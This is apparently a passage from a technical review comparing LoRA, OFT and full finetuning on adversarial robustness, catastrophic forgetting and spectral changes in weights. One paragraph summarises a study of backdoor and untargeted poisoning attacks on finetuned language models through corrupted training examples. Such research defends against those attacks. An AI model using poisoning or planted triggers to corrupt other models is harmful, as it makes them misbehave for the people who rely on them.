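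Li and colleagues also tested adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes through changes too small for people to notice. On Caltech256, a set of photographs of objects, accuracy on such images rose to about 25 per cent after 400 steps and then fell to about 10, while ordinary accuracy reached around 90. They compared methods by the area under each one's curve of ordinary against adversarial accuracy. BitFit did best on the two simplest datasets, and Compacter, which adds small trainable layers, did best on the other three. LoRA did better than full finetuning on four of the five datasets. Linear probing usually did worse than full finetuning despite training far fewer weights, so a tighter restriction on finetuning didn't reliably give a better balance between the two kinds of accuracy.

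For text, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Look Within or Look Beyond?* that full finetuning was more accurate than LoRA on AdvGLUE, which contains GLUE examples altered to mislead a model. With RoBERTa-base, LoRA was more accurate on the original examples (90.03 to 88.73) but less accurate on the altered ones (30.89 to 36.58). More than half of the gap on the altered examples comes from RTE, where full finetuning scored 41.75 and LoRA 22.22. LoRA did better on two of the six test sets.

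With the larger RoBERTa model, the adversarial gap between full finetuning and LoRA was only 1.5 points. Prefix-tuning, a PEFT method that trains extra input vectors for each layer, averaged 55.31, which is 0.13 points below the paper's reported average of 55.44 for full finetuning. That lead is doubtful because the six scores listed for full finetuning average 53.77, which would put it behind prefix-tuning.

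Liu and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-base on a version of SQuAD, a reading test, with passages altered to mislead the model. Full finetuning scored 79.24 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, and the best of three LoRA ranks scored 77.92. On the original passages, full finetuning scored 89.93 and LoRA scored 87.63. The alterations lowered full finetuning's score by 10.7 points and LoRA's by 9.7, so LoRA's lower score on the altered passages reflects weaker performance on the task in general, not greater sensitivity to the alterations.

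The paper also includes a proof that PEFT is more sensitive to disturbances, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The proof considers a small change ε to the finetuned weights. At a minimum over all weights, the slope of the loss is zero, so the loss changes only in proportion to ε². A PEFT solution is a minimum only among the updates that the method allows, so the loss may still slope in other directions, which adds a term proportional to ε. But that term can lower the loss as easily as raise it. The proof also concerns changes to the weights, while the experiments change the text.

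Attacks can also target the training data. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA and full finetuning on two kinds of attack. Backdoor attacks use corrupted examples to teach the model to misbehave when an input contains a hidden trigger, while untargeted poisoning uses them to make the model less accurate in general. LoRA resisted backdoors better than full finetuning but was more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning.

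Their theoretical analysis of very wide networks links both results to LoRA's simpler response to the training data. The size of the effect depends on the rank and on how large the random starting weights are, so LoRA's robustness varies with these settings. The result for untargeted poisoning also limits what we can conclude from the experiments on wrong labels. Steele found that low-rank LoRA could not memorise every randomly mislabelled example, but an attacker can choose which examples to corrupt and how.

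## Measurements of the weights before and after finetuning

Benchmark scores can show that one finetuned model forgot more than another, but not where in the network the damage lies. To find out, researchers compare the weight matrices before and after finetuning, usually with the singular value decomposition. It writes a matrix as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term takes the part of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ and sends it out along a direction u. Finetuning can change the singular values, turn the singular vectors (the directions u and v), or add a strong direction that the pretrained matrix did not have.

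Such changes may accompany forgetting without causing it. A higher learning rate could rotate the singular vectors and separately damage old abilities, so both effects would increase together across runs. Editing the finetuned weights is a better test because it can alter only the suspected structure and show whether the lost ability returns.

### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) finetuned the language model RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, using full finetuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. They also analysed the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. (The 2026 regression paper discussed earlier is a different work with almost the same main title.)

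On RoBERTa, full finetuning and LoRA learned the tasks about equally well. On MNLI, for example, full finetuning scored 87.5 per cent and LoRA between 86.8 and 87.4. Full finetuning still forgot more on every task, measured by the loss on a sample of pretraining text, so LoRA's better retention did not come simply from learning less. The scores were further apart on WinoGrande, where full finetuning scored 65.8 and LoRA between 62.1 and 65.5. Full finetuning was also run at only one learning rate, and a lower one might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting, as in the sweeps by Liu, Wang and Zhang.

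The weights differed in a way that the accuracies did not show. Shuttleworth and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each of the ten strongest singular vectors of each finetuned matrix and every pretrained singular vector. They called a finetuned vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity was below a threshold, such as 0.5. A vector can be unlike every pretrained vector even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, an equal mixture of all the pretrained vectors has a cosine similarity of 1/64 with each.

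LoRA produced intruders on Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256 and on RoBERTa at ranks up to 16, while full finetuning almost never did. LoRA at rank 2,048, trained on mathematics, produced none and looked much like full finetuning. The contrast was weaker for code. LoRA and full finetuning had similar numbers of intruders when the count included the weaker singular vectors, perhaps because code differs so much from ordinary text.

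A low cosine can occur without damage. When several singular values are nearly equal, a tiny update can mix their vectors without changing the space they span. An equal mixture of five pretrained vectors has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so it would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. *VeFA* (2025) objects similarly that singular vectors can change places without any loss of knowledge, and compares whole subspaces instead. Changing places alone would not create an intruder by the definition above, because that definition uses the best match among all the pretrained vectors.

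### Shrinking the intruders after training

In a learning-rate sweep on MNLI with rank-8 LoRA, runs with more intruder dimensions forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The number of intruder dimensions did not correlate significantly with test accuracy. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full finetuning, although its accuracy was similar to LoRA's at lower learning rates.

To test for a cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues edited the finetuned weights. They found the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value σ and vectors u and v, and changed the matrix to

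W0 + ΔW − (1 − λ)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. These are the results for LoRA with λ = 0.7, in per cent:

| Model and task | Rank | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions (QQP) | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, fact checking (FEVER) | 8 | +1.3 | −9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 |
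| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 |

A stronger edit, which cut the intruders to 30 per cent of their strength, removed a third of the forgetting in the rank-256 mathematics model and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 per cent. In the rank-16 model, the same edit removed 46.5 per cent of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15 per cent.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring pretrained direction of similar strength in the RoBERTa models. This increased forgetting and harmed accuracy more than shrinking the intruder did. Strengthening the intruders by half also increased forgetting, with little effect on accuracy. These results are good evidence that intruders cause part of LoRA's forgetting. However, shrinking an intruder also shortens the update, and weight averaging on CLIP showed that shortening a whole update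 can also restore old abilities. Making an equally large cut elsewhere in the update would show how much of the reduction in forgetting comes from targeting the intruders.

Intruders also can't explain why full finetuning forgot more than LoRA, since full finetuning produced almost none. Their effect was clearest when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruders. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full finetuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks.

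### Why a low-rank update can disturb the spectrum more

A rank limit restricts the number of directions in an update, but not their strength. Suppose an update has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 10. If it has rank one, its largest singular value is 10. If it is spread evenly over 16 directions, each singular value is 2.5, and if it is spread evenly over 400, each is 0.5. Among updates with the same norm, the one with the fewest directions is the most likely to create a new leading singular direction in the weights.

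Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong an update has to be. For a square matrix and an update that points in random directions, an intruder appears when the update's largest singular value exceeds

1 ÷ (average over i of z/(z² − σᵢ²)),

where the σᵢ are the pretrained singular values and z is a point just above the largest of them. Every term in the average is at least 1/z, so the threshold is never higher than z. It is lower when many pretrained singular values lie close to the top.

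They tested the threshold on 18 LoRA adapters for seven models by scaling each update up and down. In 82 per cent of layers, the first intruder appeared within a factor of two of the predicted strength. That result alone is weak support for the formula, because using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers did equally well. The formula was more useful for identifying which layers of a finished model contained intruders. Given one layer with intruders and one without from the same adapter, it ranked them correctly about 89 per cent of the time.

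With full finetuning, the updates to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, respectively. Their strongest new direction typically reached less than one per cent of the threshold. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the spreading, but spreading over 385 directions can weaken the strongest by a factor of at most about 20, so the updates were probably also small overall, as full-finetuning updates were in the FewTrans experiments.

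An update's concentration affected the damage even when its total size was the same. In one test on Mistral-7B, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the rank-256 update only in layers where doing so would exceed the threshold. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340. Strengthening the other layers by the same total amount raised it to only 39. On Qwen and Llama, the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

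The training settings determine whether LoRA crosses the threshold. With the usual settings at rank 256, 91 per cent of the adapted matrices in Mistral had intruders, but none in OLMo-2 did. Halving Mistral's learning rate lowered the share to 27 per cent and cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6 to 68.8 per cent, so the model did not forget less because it had learned less.

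The number of intruders also depends on how LoRA parameterizes the update. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A at a random matrix with equal singular values and trained only B, far fewer strong intruders appeared. Multiplying two trained matrices tends to exaggerate the differences between their strong and weak directions. With the scaling constant α fixed at 8, even a rank-768 update had an effective rank below 50, meaning that most of it lay along a few dozen directions. When α grew with the rank, the effective rank was above 100. The runs with fixed α had more intruders and more forgetting, although they could reach the same updates.

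### Changes to the strongest pretrained directions

Full finetuning must cause forgetting in some other way, possibly by changing the strongest pretrained directions. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) identified these directions by comparing each weight matrix with a random one. Nearly all the singular values of a large random matrix fall within a predictable range. In a trained matrix, some lie outside it, and the corresponding directions, which Kallel and colleagues call the spectral edge, probably encode much of what the network has learned.

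One study trained three networks from scratch on four tasks in turn and then undid the part of each weight change that involved the edge. This worsened performance on the newest task and improved performance on earlier ones in 16 of 18 comparisons. Undoing the changes in the same number of other directions restored far less performance on the earlier tasks.

Protecting the edge during training also reduced forgetting. An image classifier that learned four sets of classes forgot 28 per cent of what it had originally gained on each task, down from 54 per cent without protection, and performed almost as well on the new tasks. Protecting an equal number of other directions reduced forgetting only to 51 per cent. In a pretrained GPT-2 finetuned on four classification tasks, edge protection reduced the rise in loss on general web text from 0.31 to 0.24 nats and changed new-task accuracy by less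 than a point. The improvement on GPT-2 is modest, but it came from restricting only particular directions in each matrix.

New tasks affect the upper edge because their inputs are already strong along it. In one layer from each network, before any training on the second task, that task's inputs were six to seven times stronger along the upper edge than along the average of the other directions. This fits the approximation by Liu, Wang and Zhang, in which an update causes more forgetting when it acts on directions that old inputs share.

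Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their October 2026 comparison of six PEFT methods. After finetuning, they restored the pretrained singular vectors for the strongest, middle or weakest group of directions. Restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting most for every method. With LoRA, this lowered mathematics accuracy by only one point on Qwen2.5-7B, but by 27 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The same directions can carry both the new skill and the damage to old ones, so protecting them can also reduce accuracy on the new task.

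The weakest directions may matter too. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports that finetuning either end of the spectrum does more damage than finetuning the middle, and GPT-2 forgot less when Kallel and colleagues protected both ends instead of only the upper one.

### Does preserving singular values and angles protect knowledge?

OFT's fixed singular values and angles can explain better retention only if other methods change these quantities noticeably and that change causes forgetting.

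The disturbance is usually small. To first order, an update ΔW changes the singular value σᵢ by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ. Written in terms of the singular vectors, an n by n update has n² entries, and only the n diagonal ones change the singular values. If the update is randomly oriented, the diagonal entries account for 1/n of its squared size, so the singular values move by about 1/√n of its size, or 1.6 per cent when n is 4096. Li and colleagues measured 3 to 4 per cent for LoRA and two of its variants on Llama, and 11 per cent for a third variant. As noted at the start, the angles hardly changed either.

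Li and colleagues then restored the pretrained singular values and kept the finetuned singular vectors. At the largest adapter sizes, task scores changed by at most one percentage point. Changes in the singular values therefore contributed little to learning. Most of the useful change was in the singular vectors, which OFT also rotates. OFT's guarantee doesn't rule out intruders, because a large enough rotation can move a singular vector far from every pretrained one.

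*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and tries to keep the strongest singular vectors where they are. It estimates how sensitive the loss is to different weight changes. In the first attention layer of three models, the top five per cent of singular directions accounted for about 20 per cent of this sensitivity. This supports protecting those directions, though most of the sensitivity lies elsewhere.

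When Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, the orthogonal methods had no consistent advantage in retention. Forgetting here is the rise in loss on general text after training on code, in thousandths of a nat:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| OFT | 2.2 | 25.0 |
| HRA, built from reflections | 2.9 | 15.1 |
| PiSSA | 4.3 | 43.0 |

LoRA scored two points lower than OFT on one of Llama's two coding tests and about the same on the other, so it may have learned slightly less. On mathematics, LoRA forgot least in four of six settings, while OFT forgot least on Llama at the largest adapter size. An image generator finetuned to draw 28 particular objects copied them about equally well with LoRA and OFT, but OFT changed unrelated images more at all four adapter sizes. At three of those sizes, OFT did better on another measure of retention,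 the error in removing noise from ordinary photographs.

The results of the PEFT-Arena benchmark by Huang and colleagues favoured OFT, but they also make it unlikely that preserved singular values are the reason. On Qwen, after training on mathematics, OFT lost 2.60 points of general ability with blocks of 32 and 11.00 with blocks of 64, although both versions preserve the singular values and angles almost exactly. On Llama-3.2-3B, OFT with blocks of 32 lost 12.30 points and full finetuning lost 13.20, but full finetuning gained about twice as much in mathematics.

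OFT's advantage also depended on the training signal. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen's general score rose one to two points with OFT, LoRA and full finetuning. After reinforcement learning on medicine, the score held steady with OFT but fell about four points with the other two methods. Huang and colleagues link forgetting to changes in how a model's internal representations of different texts relate to one another, and these relations changed least with OFT. This link is only a correlation, and because the benchmark used single runs, the differences may be due to chance.

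### Keeping tasks orthogonal to one another

O-LoRA, a method for learning several tasks in turn, also relies on orthogonality. It trains a separate low-rank update for each task and keeps the new update's directions orthogonal to those of earlier updates. Unlike OFT, it doesn't preserve singular values or the angles between neurons. OFT has no constraint that keeps the updates for different tasks orthogonal to each other, so evidence about one method doesn't apply to the other.

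The reasoning behind O-LoRA starts from the effect of an update Δ on an old task's loss,

change in loss ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the old task's gradient and H its curvature. If Δ is orthogonal to g, the first term vanishes. But g is already close to zero once the model has learned the old task well, so most of the forgetting comes from the second term. Orthogonality reduces that term only if it also keeps the update away from directions of high curvature.

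Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, compared O-LoRA with plain LoRA on ten image classification tasks in sequence. At rank 8, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 12.9 points with O-LoRA and 13.5 with plain LoRA, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73, five seeds). The comparison provides little evidence about whether orthogonality helps, because O-LoRA barely changed the angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces, which averaged about 60 degrees with both methods. Adding a curvature-based penalty to LoRA reduced forgetting more, to 9.0 points.

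Steele also proposes a general law,

forgetting = a(1 − cos²θ) + b,

where θ is the smallest angle between two tasks' gradient subspaces. The fitted value of a is positive, so the law predicts more forgetting when tasks are closer to orthogonal, the reverse of the idea behind O-LoRA. It fitted synthetic tasks almost perfectly, but on the real images the overall correlation had the opposite sign (−0.51). Steele attributes this to differences in task difficulty and reports a positive correlation within most layers. The proof doesn't settle the matter, since its first-order term shrinks as the angle grows and the law's main term increases.

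The claim that rank hardly matters for dissimilar tasks is also uncertain. On the images, forgetting was 8.6 points at rank 4, 13.5 at rank 8 and 12.7 at rank 16. Forgetting was also lowest at rank 4 on a sequence of language tasks, though by a smaller margin.

### Orthogonality or control of length?

An orthogonality constraint often fixes the lengths of vectors as well as the angles between them, so a benefit could come from either. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) separated the two in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, which is mostly about pretraining. They gave each row of a weight matrix a direction of unit length and a trainable scale, then required the rows within blocks to be orthogonal. In models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, no block size used throughout the network reliably improved on controlling each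 row separately, and large blocks did worse.

They also retested POET, which pretrains a model by applying learned orthogonal transformations to fixed random matrices, much as OFT does to pretrained ones. In a short run, POET's advantage over AdamW fell from 0.031 to 0.009 nats with numbers stored at higher precision for both methods. POET did worse than AdamW in a separate set of longer runs. Comparisons with poorly tuned full-finetuning baselines have a similar problem.

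StelLA is a variant of LoRA finetuning that writes its update as USVᵀ and makes the columns of U and V orthogonal. On commonsense questions with Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues found that fixing only the length of each column raised accuracy by 2.12 points over unconstrained factors. Also making the columns orthogonal lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. Strong weight decay on the unconstrained factors, which penalises large weights without fixing the column lengths, recovered about 88 per cent of the gain.

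PSOFT is closer to OFT, since it applies a learned rotation within the space of a pretrained matrix's strongest directions. At learning rates chosen on validation data, it scored 80.55 per cent. Replacing the rotation with an unconstrained matrix gave 80.95 per cent, and fixing only the lengths of that matrix's rows gave 81.07. PSOFT outscored the fixed-length version at another learning rate, so these results don't establish which method is best, but they give no sign that orthogonality improved accuracy. Neither of Hu and colleagues' tests measured forgetting or included OFT itself. The closest test of OFT's retention is still the tuned comparison by Li and colleagues, which did not include full finetuning.
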